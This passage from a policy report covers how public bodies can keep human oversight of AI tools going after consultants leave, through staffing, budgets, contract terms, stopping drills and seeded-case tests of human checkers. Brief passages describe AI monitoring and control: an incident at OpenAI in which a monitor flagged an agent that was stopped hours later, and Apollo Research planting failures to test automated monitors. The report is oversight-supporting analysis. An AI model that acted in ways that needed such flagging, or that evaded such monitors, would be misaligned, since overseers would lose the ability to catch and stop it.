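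Gradual withdrawal cannot make up for missing money. Two charities in Honduras connected their health workers to the public health system before withdrawing, but in the second year the government ran short of money for the workers' travel to training, and the links weakened.

### Permanent posts and a recurrent budget line

The Cabinet Office defines consultants' work as time-limited and outside an organisation's business as usual, a definition the National Audit Office reproduces. Checking a monthly sample is business as usual, so it needs an employee whose job description includes it and a named deputy who can do it when that employee is ill or leaves.

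A deputy who is named but never does the work will lose the skill. The benefits office could have the deputy draw the sample every third month and lead one rehearsal a year of switching off the tool. Sixty extra hours of practice a year would cost €2,250. The practice would protect the office if one person left, which is the most common way for a small team to lose a skill.

The evidence for paid posts is reasonably good. Unpaid health workers in Bolivia, Honduras and Kenya generally did less once the charities' gifts and supplies stopped, whereas health workers paid by India's government continued. Rogers and Coates found that Indian workers paid for specific results, such as immunisations, performed more consistently than those on a fixed salary. Payment for results would work badly in AI oversight, because paying checkers for overrides would also reward wrong ones.

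A recurrent budget line covers these people and their equipment. For the benefits tool alone, the monthly sample takes 900 hours a year, or €33,750. If hosting, licences and supplier support add €20,000, the total is €53,750. The office should start paying at least part of this during the project. In Kenya, farmers who had received free advice refused to pay when the advisers began charging at the end of the project, while animal-health workers who had charged from the start kept their customers. A finance director who first sees the cost of oversight after the consultants leave may also refuse to pay.

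Putting oversight money on a separate budget line makes it easier to defend, but also easier to find and cut. Water committees in Bolivia and Honduras kept their distance from local governments because they feared officials would spend user fees on something else. Many of the Bolivian committees also presented their accounts at monthly meetings. An office could report each year what it budgeted for oversight, what it spent and how many samples it drew, so a cut would at least be visible.

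*Sustaining Development* (Rogers and Coates, 2016), a shorter version of the study, adds that most projects' plans ignored predictable shocks. For a public body, these include a hiring freeze, an election and a supplier retiring a model. The body can decide in advance which checks would continue with half the staff.

### Ownership and problem-driven iterative adaptation

Posts and budgets are more likely to survive if people inside the organisation want the work done. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Elements That Enhance Institutional Capacity Development in World Bank Projects* (2023) examined 64 of the group's own reports on sub-Saharan Africa for evidence of this. The evaluators marked each relevant passage as a success or a challenge in building institutions. Successes made up at least 70 per cent of these passages in 66 per cent of the cases rated moderately satisfactory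 or better overall, but in only 10 per cent of those rated lower.

The evaluators divided institutional capacity into three parts. Ownership by interest groups, meaning the support of people who can influence a policy, correlated strongly with the overall rating. Organisational arrangements had a weaker correlation that was not statistically significant, and the reform of laws and policies had none. This is a discouraging result for consultants whose main product is a policy, although the evaluators suggest that the reports may have contained too little information about policy reform.

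These are only correlations, and an evaluator who liked a project might have rated both its institutions and its results highly. The ratings also do not measure whether anything lasted. Still, the evaluators drew a similar conclusion from the cases, finding that projects ran into trouble when they relied on a single leader, often someone in government. The benefits office would face the same risk if it relied on an enthusiastic head of digital services who then retired. Involving checkers, claimants' groups and elected councillors could make the work less dependent on one person.

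Problem-driven iterative adaptation is a method for building that support. Its developers, Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, designed it as a response to the copied institutions and overloaded organisations they had described in earlier work. In Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, they criticise development agencies for trying to speed up reform with "transplanted best practice". Their alternative has four parts:

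- Start from a problem that local people recognise, instead of a solution from elsewhere.
- Get permission from those in charge to try things that may fail.
- Test small changes, review the results quickly and adjust.
- Involve many people, including those who will have to do the work.

In the benefits office, the problem might be that people who have just changed jobs wait weeks longer for their money. A checker, an analyst and a caseworker could pull 50 such claims, find that the tool misreads late employer files, and try a manual check for a month. If the check worked, they would keep it and look for the next problem. They might end up with much the same monthly sample a consultant would have recommended, but they would know why they needed it.

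The evidence for the method is mainly case studies, many of them by its developers or their collaborators. Teams that choose it may have unusually good leaders, so their success does not show how the method would work elsewhere. The World Bank finding on ownership is consistent with the theory but is not a test of it.

One risk is overloading local staff. In *Design for Sustainability*, Marais and Meyer describe a project they worked on that introduced tablet computers in 26 rural South African schools. As the team learned, it expanded the design from six components to 12, partly to make up for poor buildings and unfilled posts. The project's requests overwhelmed school principals and a district official who coordinated the project locally, so the team split the work into modules that each school could take on when it was ready. Marais and Meyer also blame three-year funding cycles, which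 leave too little time to train local people while temporary staff do the work.

Iteration also suits some parts of oversight better than others. Pritchett and colleagues accept that some problems have a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine. Similarly, an office does not need to experiment to learn that somebody should have the power to switch off a tool, but it may need several attempts to design a sample that its checkers will keep reading.

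### Contract terms on knowledge, access and exit

Contracts can prevent losses that training cannot repair, such as logs that disappear with the consultants' cloud account. They can also require the consultants to teach. The Cabinet Office's *Knowledge and Skills Guidance Note* (2022), the UK government's current text on this, says that every consultancy assignment should by default produce knowledge and pass it on, along with the related skills, "across government". *The Consultancy Playbook* (2022), also from the Cabinet Office, likewise aims to improve the civil service's abilities by transferring knowledge and skills at every stage of a contract.

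The guidance on retaining consultants' knowledge has itself gone out of date. According to the Cabinet Office's *Procurement Policy Note 02/22* (2022), consultants' knowledge was to be shared through an online exchange run by the Government Consulting Hub, an in-house consulting unit. The note also mentions an earlier commitment to update such playbooks every year. The government closed the hub in January 2023 and discontinued the exchange. In November 2025 the National Audit Office found that the playbook had not been updated since 2022 and still referred readers to the hub, although a revision was under way. The Cabinet Office's web page still lists both the playbook and the note.

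The wording also allows knowledge to be shared "across government" as a slide deck without anyone in the client's office learning to do the work. The National Audit Office goes further and wants contracts to name the skills civil servants will gain and how, with the transfer running throughout the project. A benefits office could require in its contract that its own analyst draw, check and report a sample without help by month six.

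The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public buyers ready-made contract terms for the AI system itself. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not state its official position.

| Need | What the supplier must do | Gap for the overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Hand over technical documents and instructions at delivery, and update them at least after every substantial modification | Smaller updates may bring no new documents |
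| Logs | Keep the logs under its control and hand them over when the contract ends | Live access is optional |
| Testing | Test before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if asked | No test copy of later versions |
| Audit | Cooperate with an audit once a year or after a substantial modification | The buyer pays the auditor and usually a fee to the supplier |
| Exit | Explain how to keep managing the system's risks | The clause is optional |

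Under the clauses, a change is a substantial modification only if the supplier did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A supplier that planned from the start to retrain its model every quarter could argue that no retraining qualifies. The benefits office should therefore add its own terms, such as 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its data, a version number on every score, and a test copy.

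The optional clauses on live logs and exit are also worth including. An office that gets its logs only at the end of a four-year contract cannot use them to oversee the tool during the contract. Extra terms may raise the supplier's price. A yearly audit that takes an outside auditor five days would cost another €5,000 at the rate assumed here, plus the supplier's fee.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells considers the 2025 revision of the clauses minor and its official commentary of little help in fitting them into a full contract. According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, buyers can use a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

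The clauses require the supplier of the AI system to build in ways for people to override and stop the system, but do not require the buyer to employ anyone to do so. They also do not cover a separate firm that sets up the governance. The office needs a second set of terms for that firm, under which the office owns the dashboard, the test claims and the analysis code, and has all of them running under its own account before the final payment.

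### A shared oversight unit for small bodies

A small council with one AI system may need only 80 hours of retesting a year, if the system changes four times and each test takes 20 hours. That is a twentieth of a full-time post, which is too little to attract or keep a specialist. Twenty such councils together need 1,600 hours, or one full-time post. If they jointly hire two specialists, the work can continue when one leaves, and the specialists have time left to answer questions and train new starters. Each council then pays €6,000 a year.

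A shared unit could also notice that five councils had reported the same fault, and would have more influence over the supplier than any single council. Each council would still need its own checkers and a manager with the power to stop the tool, because a tester 80 kilometres away cannot tell whether staff are reading the files.

DHIS2's local support groups are an example of shared expertise that remains after a project ends. The other precedents are in-house consulting units, which advise government bodies but do not oversee their AI. According to the National Audit Office, Germany's dates from 2008 and employs more than 900 people. France has had one in some form since 2007, and Australia set one up in 2023. These units show that governments can maintain shared expertise for years, but not that it improves oversight.

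Britain's Government Consulting Hub, a shared unit that charged departments for its work, opened in May 2021 and had 70 to 100 staff. The government closed it after 20 months as part of an effort to cut the number of civil servants. The fees did not protect it because its staff still counted towards the total. Councils that set up a shared unit could reduce the risk of closure by owning it jointly and requiring members to give two years' notice before they leave.

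### Suspending a system when its oversight posts are empty

A suspension rule would require the office to switch off its tool if nobody holds the posts that oversee it. Every other arrangement can lapse while the tool keeps running, so a lapse causes managers little trouble. Under this rule, an empty post would disrupt daily work, which would give the head of the office a reason to fill it.

A rule that suspends an AI system while its oversight post is vacant resembles the EU AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system, but the Act does not say that a vacancy makes a system risky. The vacancy rule has little or no track record, so the case for it rests on incentives and arithmetic.

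Suppose a fifth of post-holders leave each year and replacing one takes three months. A single post would be empty for about 17 days a year on average. If a trained deputy can take over, the office would have to suspend its tool only when both posts are empty. That would happen for less than one day a year on average, assuming people leave independently. If replacing someone takes nine months, the averages rise to about 48 days for a single post and six days for both. An office with a deputy and quick recruitment would therefore rarely have to suspend its tool.

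An office that goes without a good tool for a month could miss many errors. If 30 per cent of flagged claims and 2 per cent of unflagged claims contain an error, the tool's 400 monthly flags include 120 errors, while a random draw of 400 claims would include about 19. The office's old rules would probably do better than a random draw, but could still miss dozens of the errors the tool would have flagged. Going without a weak tool such as Rotterdam's matters much less, because it beat random selection by only ten percentage points in its pilot.

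A manager facing those losses will look for exemptions, as the health supervisors in Udaipur did. The rule would be harder to evade if the suspension began automatically after, say, 20 working days, and if only elected councillors could postpone it, in public and for a fixed period. The office could also evade the rule by appointing someone who has neither the time nor the training, so a post should count as filled only if its holder has recently done the work, for example by completing last month's sample.

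Suspension makes most sense for a system whose work can wait, such as one that picks claims for checking. Suddenly switching off a tool that sorts emergency calls could cause more harm than a few weeks of limited oversight. In that case, the rule could instead require the body to bring in temporary overseers within days.

### Whether consultants weaken the state

In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that heavy use of consultants leaves governments less able to govern. Organisations learn by doing, so a ministry that hires a firm for a task gives up the chance to learn it. The ministry then becomes more likely to hire a firm next time and less able to judge the firm's work. The firm has little reason to end this dependence, since it can sell the next project. Rotterdam, which kept turning to outside experts, fits the argument well.

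Governments may hire consultants because they are already weak, rather than become weak by hiring them. Departments told the National Audit Office that limits on pay and hiring make it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff, and that they sometimes use consultants to fill the gaps. The British government also closed its own consulting unit. Banning consultants would not have lifted the limits on pay and hiring or kept the unit open.

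In the National Audit Office's survey, 86 per cent of the 48 officials who answered a question about consultants' contribution called it valuable. But the respondents worked in commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so they were partly judging their own decisions. Consultants can also do excellent work that the client cannot continue.

Statistical studies give the critics some support. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) analysed English hospital trusts over four years and found that higher spending on consultants went with lower efficiency. This may be because struggling hospitals hire consultants more often, which is hard to rule out with this kind of data. Efficiency is also different from the ability to manage without consultants. Testing the claim across British government would be difficult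 because the government records only what it spends on consultants, not how it uses them. Even the spending figure, about £1.36 billion for central government in 2022–23, may be much too low.

There is also a good case that temporary outside oversight is better than none, because some of its benefits need no upkeep. The aid projects' pipes and newly planted forests remained after the free materials stopped, and a corrected design fault can last too. If consultants find in their first month that the benefits tool wrongly delays 20 claims a month, and the supplier fixes it, the repair prevents 1,200 wrongful delays over five years, even if every later check lapses. Outsiders can also start while the office is still recruiting.

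The argument is weaker if the consultants' presence persuades the office to switch the tool on, because the fair comparison is then with no tool at all. A nine-month project followed by years of use without oversight could leave claimants worse off than the old rules did, and a consultants' policy that nobody applied would make the tool look safer than it was. A public body that can afford only temporary help should therefore use it to decide whether to adopt a system or to repair one already in use. It should also set a date for switching the system off unless it has found permanent overseers by then.

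### Two ways to spend €900,000 over five years

The choice between a large project and permanent staff can be worked out for the council with 12 AI systems from the earlier example. One plan pays for a large project and no posts. The other pays for a smaller project and two permanent posts. Both cost €900,000 over five years, under these assumptions:

- Routine oversight takes 1,860 hours a year: 960 for retests of all 12 systems and 900 for the benefits tool's monthly sample.
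- Consultants work 7.5-hour days. Their prices and the employees' salaries are those used above and do not change.
- Hosting, licences and supplier support cost €20,000 a year under either plan.
- The large project buys 800 consultant days in the first year, and the consultants do all of that year's routine work.
- After they leave, existing staff do half the routine work in the second year. That amount then falls by a fifth each year as trained people leave.
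- The smaller project buys 200 consultant days in the first year. Two new full-time employees start at once and do half of that year's routine work while they learn and help with the set-up.
- From the second year, each of the two posts has a productive holder 90 per cent of the time, because a fifth of holders leave each year and a replacement takes six months to find and train. Departures are independent, and unspent salaries pay for recruitment.
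- One employee working alone can do 1,600 of the 1,860 hours.

| Year | Large project: spending | Large project: hours of oversight | Smaller project and two posts: spending | Smaller project and two posts: hours of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €820,000 | 1,860 | €340,000 | 930 |
| 2 | €20,000 | 930 | €140,000 | 1,795 |
| 3 | €20,000 | 744 | €140,000 | 1,795 |
| 4 | €20,000 | 595 | €140,000 | 1,795 |
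| 5 | €20,000 | 476 | €140,000 | 1,795 |
| Total | €900,000 | 4,605 | €900,000 | 8,110 |

The two posts deliver 87 per cent of the oversight the council needs over five years, and the large project delivers 50 per cent. But the large project would get a better completion rating at the end of the first year, because it would have done twice as much checking by then. It would still be slightly ahead in total hours at the end of the second year.

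The large project also has a hidden cost of about €103,000. After the consultants leave, existing staff spend about 2,750 hours on oversight that they would otherwise spend on their other duties.

The result depends most on how much of the work existing staff take on. If they did all of it in the second year and their contribution then fell by a fifth each year, the large project would deliver 79 per cent. If their contribution fell by only 8 per cent a year, roughly the rate in the assisted weaving plants, the large project would deliver 91 per cent, more than the two posts would. Existing staff would then have to spend about 6,600 hours on the work over four years, equivalent to one unbudgeted full-time job.

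If the council abolished both posts at the end of the second year and nobody else took over the work, the plan would deliver only 29 per cent of the oversight needed over the five years. The council should therefore approve the posts in its recurrent budget before it signs the consultants' contract.

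## Tests that show whether oversight still works

Two permanent posts would give the council more hours of oversight than the large project, but its checkers might still miss faulty scores. To test whether they would catch them, the council has to give them some faulty scores and see what they do.

### Why counts of activity mislead

In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, retrained its screeners in response to undercover tests. About 98 per cent had completed the eight-hour course by the end of the fiscal year, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. But the TSA did not measure whether its courses improved security. Officials at nine airports said that screeners learned some new procedures by reading them and signing a binder to confirm they had done so. Screeners said this did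 not ensure they could apply the changes.

A signed review does not prove that the reviewer exercised judgment. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who rejects a candidate with one click because of a low automated score. The ICO does not count this as meaningful human involvement, even though a person made the final decision.

Two completed reviews can also differ in how much the reviewer checked. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial briefs drafted by AI, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. When the reviewer could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught a third of the planted errors. With nine lookups, it caught them all. A log of completed reviews would look the same in both conditions. The experiment did not involve people.

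A low override rate, like those in Poland and Spain, is just as ambiguous. Checkers would override 2 per cent of flagged claims if the benefits tool misjudged 2 per cent and they corrected every mistake, but also if it misjudged 10 per cent and they corrected only a fifth. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) therefore calls for agencies to test whether people can still detect an AI system's failures after long exposure to it.

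### How to run seeded cases

A seeded case in the benefits office might be a fictitious claim that the tool has scored at 87 because it found no employer, although a payslip in the file names one. A checker who reads the file should clear the claim. The council's internal auditors, who do not report to the head of the benefits office, could run the test as follows:

1. Two experienced caseworkers from outside the team write each case, using old claims as models, and agree on the right answer.
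2. The auditors give the claimant a fictitious identity and block all payments and letters.
3. They add a few cases to the ordinary queue each month, so that the test has no recognisable date.
4. They record the checker's decision and her reasons, withdraw the case and tell her the result.
5. They count the misses and compare the total with a limit set in advance.

Some seeded cases should go into the monthly sample of unflagged claims, where the checker has to find an error the tool missed. The auditors also need cases where the tool is right, because a checker who overrode every score would catch every seeded error.

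*EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They also often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. The auditors should therefore count what a checker does with the claim, even if she writes a sceptical comment.

### How many seeded cases are enough

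If checkers miss a share p of errors, the chance that they catch n seeded errors in a row is (1 − p)^n. After a perfect result, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 cases this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent, and for 60 cases it is about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers. The table also shows the bound when the checkers miss some cases, which takes a longer calculation.

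| Seeded errors | All caught | One missed | Three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 34% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

A perfect result on 20 test cases is weak reassurance because the checkers could still be missing one error in seven. That figure assumes the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the auditors plant only obvious mistakes, the test can't measure how often checkers miss subtle ones, however many cases it includes.

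The results give a much better estimate of the team's miss rate than of any one person's. If four checkers share 60 cases, each gets 15, and one who catches all 15 could still have a miss rate of 18 per cent.

Sixty cases a year would take perhaps 60 hours to write, at an hour each, and 30 hours to check, at half an hour each. The total of 90 hours is a tenth of the time the monthly sample takes. The cases would add little more than 1 per cent to the 4,800 flagged claims that the team handles in a year.

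### A baseline at handover

Suppose the council first runs the test in 2030 and the checkers miss 15 of 60 seeded errors. The result is poor, but the council can't tell whether the checkers have got worse since the consultants left or were never any better. Retraining might restore a lost skill, but a team that never had it may need a different way of working.

A test at handover would let the council tell whether the checkers later got worse. If they missed six of 60 test cases at handover, their miss rate was about 10 per cent. The council could then treat 11 or more misses in any later annual test of 60 cases as a failure. If the miss rate were still 10 per cent, the checkers would fail by chance in about 3 per cent of years. If it had risen to 25 per cent, they would fail in 91 per cent of years.

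Smaller tests are much worse at revealing decline. If the office used 20 cases each time and the number caught fell from 18 to 15, the catch rate would also drop from 90 to 75 per cent. But chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in five.

The baseline is uncertain, because six misses in 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19 per cent. It would be worth using 120 cases at handover, when the consultants can still help to write them. The auditors should choose the cases, because a high catch rate at handover makes the consultants look good and a low one makes any later decline in the office look smaller. The auditors could also keep a third of the cases secret and reuse them later with new names and amounts, so that the later test is about as hard as the first.

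If the checkers fail, the auditors need to find out why before anyone orders more training. TSA testers sort failures into three causes: not knowing the procedure, performing it badly, and not treating it as important enough. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that testers were unsure how to tell these apart, and that some chose one cause by default after ruling out the other two. The benefits office could learn more by asking a checker who missed an error to recheck the file with no time limit. If she finds the error at once, she probably needs fewer claims per day rather than more training.

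### Stopping the tool and working without it

An auditor could begin a stopping drill by giving the deputy a note that the tool now gives everyone with a new job a score above 90. The auditor records when the deputy reads the note, when someone decides to stop the tool, when it stops producing scores, and when the checkers receive their first claims from the fallback.

Timing each step separately shows where the delay is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that use AI agents in their own research. It describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that. Timing only the first human response would have given 18 minutes and missed the longest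 delay.

The benefits office should then work without the tool for a full day, using its old rules to choose about 20 claims to check. It can run the tool on that day's claims the next morning, before any payments go out, so the drill doesn't let errors through.

The drill tests whether staff have the authority and skill to stop the tool and whether the fallback works. It is a weak test of their willingness to act, which Gaube and colleagues also list as a condition for intervening. Stopping the tool for a day with the auditor's approval is much easier than stopping it during a backlog and explaining the decision to an angry director.

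### Records, switches and repairs

To test the records, an auditor picks ten random decisions from the past year and asks the office to explain them. For each one, the office must produce the logs that a retest needs and the checker's reasons. Someone who did not handle the claim should be able to follow the explanation. An office that deletes its logs after six months will fail on roughly half of the claims.

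An unannounced check shows whether controls are switched on, as the inspection after Malawi's Cashgate scandal did. The auditor could try a former employee's login, enter a test claim that should trigger an alert, and look for refusals that lacked the required second reading. Controls can be switched off for innocent reasons and then left off. GAO reported that when some US airports installed new X-ray machines, software problems led the TSA to turn off a system that tested screeners with false images of weapons, and it stayed off for an extended period. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports sent headquarters no results from these tests. The TSA had no process to check whether every airport had reported, but according to GAO it has since carried out a GAO recommendation to collect complete data.

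In the last test, the auditor picks ten errors from complaints, appeals and overrides, and finds out who took charge of each, what they changed and whether anyone retested the tool. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record how severe each defect was, how long it took to discover and whether a person had reviewed the work. The benefits office could keep the same kind of record to identify errors that its checkers had reviewed and approved.

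Such a trace would have shown that, by September 2018, a new agency-wide process at the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine security weaknesses its inspectors had submitted since 2015. GAO reported that the TSA sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should start work, and that it later added deadlines for steps such as naming an owner for each weakness.

The limits in this table are illustrative, since no standard exists for a benefits office.

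| Test | Who runs it | How often | What counts as failure | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Internal auditors | 60 errors a year, spread over the months | 11 or more misses | Second readings of some claims, a search for the cause, and a retest within three months |
| Stopping drill | An auditor, with the deputy in charge | Yearly, and when the manager or deputy changes | Tool still running after two hours, or no working fallback that day | A repeat within a month, and suspension of the tool after a second failure |
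| Past decisions | An auditor | Ten claims, twice a year | Any claim the office cannot explain within two working days | A new review of that claim, and a repair to the logs |
| Unannounced check | An auditor or outside security tester | Twice a year, and after major updates | Any control off without a signed and dated reason | Restoration the same day, and a review of decisions made in the meantime |
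| Error trace | An auditor | Ten errors a year | No owner after ten working days, or no tested fix after 90 days | A deadline from councillors, or limits on the tool's use |

### What seeded tests have found

Airports use seeded cases on a far larger scale than any benefits office could. In threat-image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software tells the screener that the threat was not real, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

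In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose detection rate was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 1.5 times the odds of passing.

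But the screeners detected a larger share of the projected images than of the real items (79 per cent). Projected images are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following a trend, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. A benefits office should expect its seeded cases to overstate its checkers' performance in the same way.

The false images may also help screeners notice real threats, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see and most screeners never see a real bomb. At this airport, 2.9 per cent of bags carried a projected threat, and screeners learned at once whether they had caught it. If the benefits tool improves until it misjudges only one file in 100, seeded errors could similarly help its checkers stay attentive.

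Forensic laboratories also use the method, and their work is closer to office work. The Houston Forensic Science Center creates mock evidence and aims to submit an amount equal to 5 per cent of each section's output from the previous year, according to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports on 317 blood samples submitted between September 2015 and July 2018. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 samples that contained none. By the formula above, their false-positive rate could still have been as high as 3 per cent.

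The closest test of a public benefit comes from the US health insurance marketplace, where GAO auditors applied for subsidised cover for fictitious people. The marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024, according to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025). Of 20 more for 2025, 18 still had subsidised cover that September, as Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports. GAO warns that these results cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled. But they resemble its results for 2014 to 2016, so repeated testing had not led to an adequate fix.

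No public body appears to have published a seeded-case test of staff who review an AI system's output. Apollo Research has planted failures to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo know of no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Research on human oversight consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

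Guidance has started to recommend such tests. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its advice on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and auditing a sample of decisions where they agreed with the system. Auditing needs no fictitious cases, but someone must then work out the right answer for each sampled decision.

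### Objections to testing staff

Checkers may learn to recognise the tests. This happened at US airports, where TSA staff tested their own colleagues. GAO watched one test during which the official in charge stood at the checkpoint, and a screener elsewhere said the testers always used the same bag. When a contractor repeated the local tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than the earlier results suggested.

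The detection rate at the European airport also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing more images, especially easy ones, when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent. The benefits office's auditors could retire any case that every checker catches, except those they keep for comparison with the baseline. A test that some checkers recognise is still useful, because a team that fails it would probably do worse on real claims.

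Staff may also feel watched. The council should tell them that seeded cases exist, explain what it does with the results and report figures only for the team. Team figures also make statistical sense, because individual scores need many cases to be reliable. Buser and colleagues found that distinguishing stronger from weaker screeners with the minimum acceptable reliability took roughly 100 images per screener. Decisions with consequences for an individual call for higher reliability, which took an average of 214 images. At 15 cases a year, a checker would need about 14 years to reach that number.

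The most serious objection is that tests could harm real claimants. A test must never change a real person's score, file or place in the queue, so the auditors should use only invented claimants and never plant errors in live claims. The office needs extra staff time for the test cases, or real claims will wait longer. A checker might telephone the invented employer or refer the invented claimant to fraud investigators, so an auditor must be available to intercept the call or referral. The office must also keep test cases out of its statistics and out of any data the supplier uses to retrain the tool.

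### Who should receive the results

The ICO advises organisations to report test results to senior management and key stakeholders. For a public body, that should include someone outside the tested office, because the head of that office has a reason to soften a bad result. The TSA sent the White House budget office detection rates from its airports' own tests as a measure of performance, although headquarters testers were getting lower rates at checkpoints. In October 2018, the TSA told the budget office that it was reassessing the quality of those results.

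The council's auditors should send the full results to the head of the benefits office and the councillors' audit committee on the same day. The head can add a reply but not edit the figures. The council can publish the totals each year while keeping the cases secret. The consultants should see the results too if part of their fee depends on the office's performance after they leave, but they should not run the test.

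Outside scrutiny can also make people more secretive. Officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues often described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some censored themselves before consulting those units. If a bad test result mainly brings blame, managers will look for ways to warn their staff before the next one.

In fiscal year 2018, the TSA began to judge airport security directors partly on whether their local test results came close to those of headquarters testers, which gave them a reason to measure honestly. TSA officials said that the gap between the two sets of results had generally narrowed by the first half of that year, but at checkpoints it was still larger than the agency's limit. Similarly, the benefits office's supervisors could run a few seeded cases each quarter, and the council could judge the office's head on how closely their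 results matched the auditors'.
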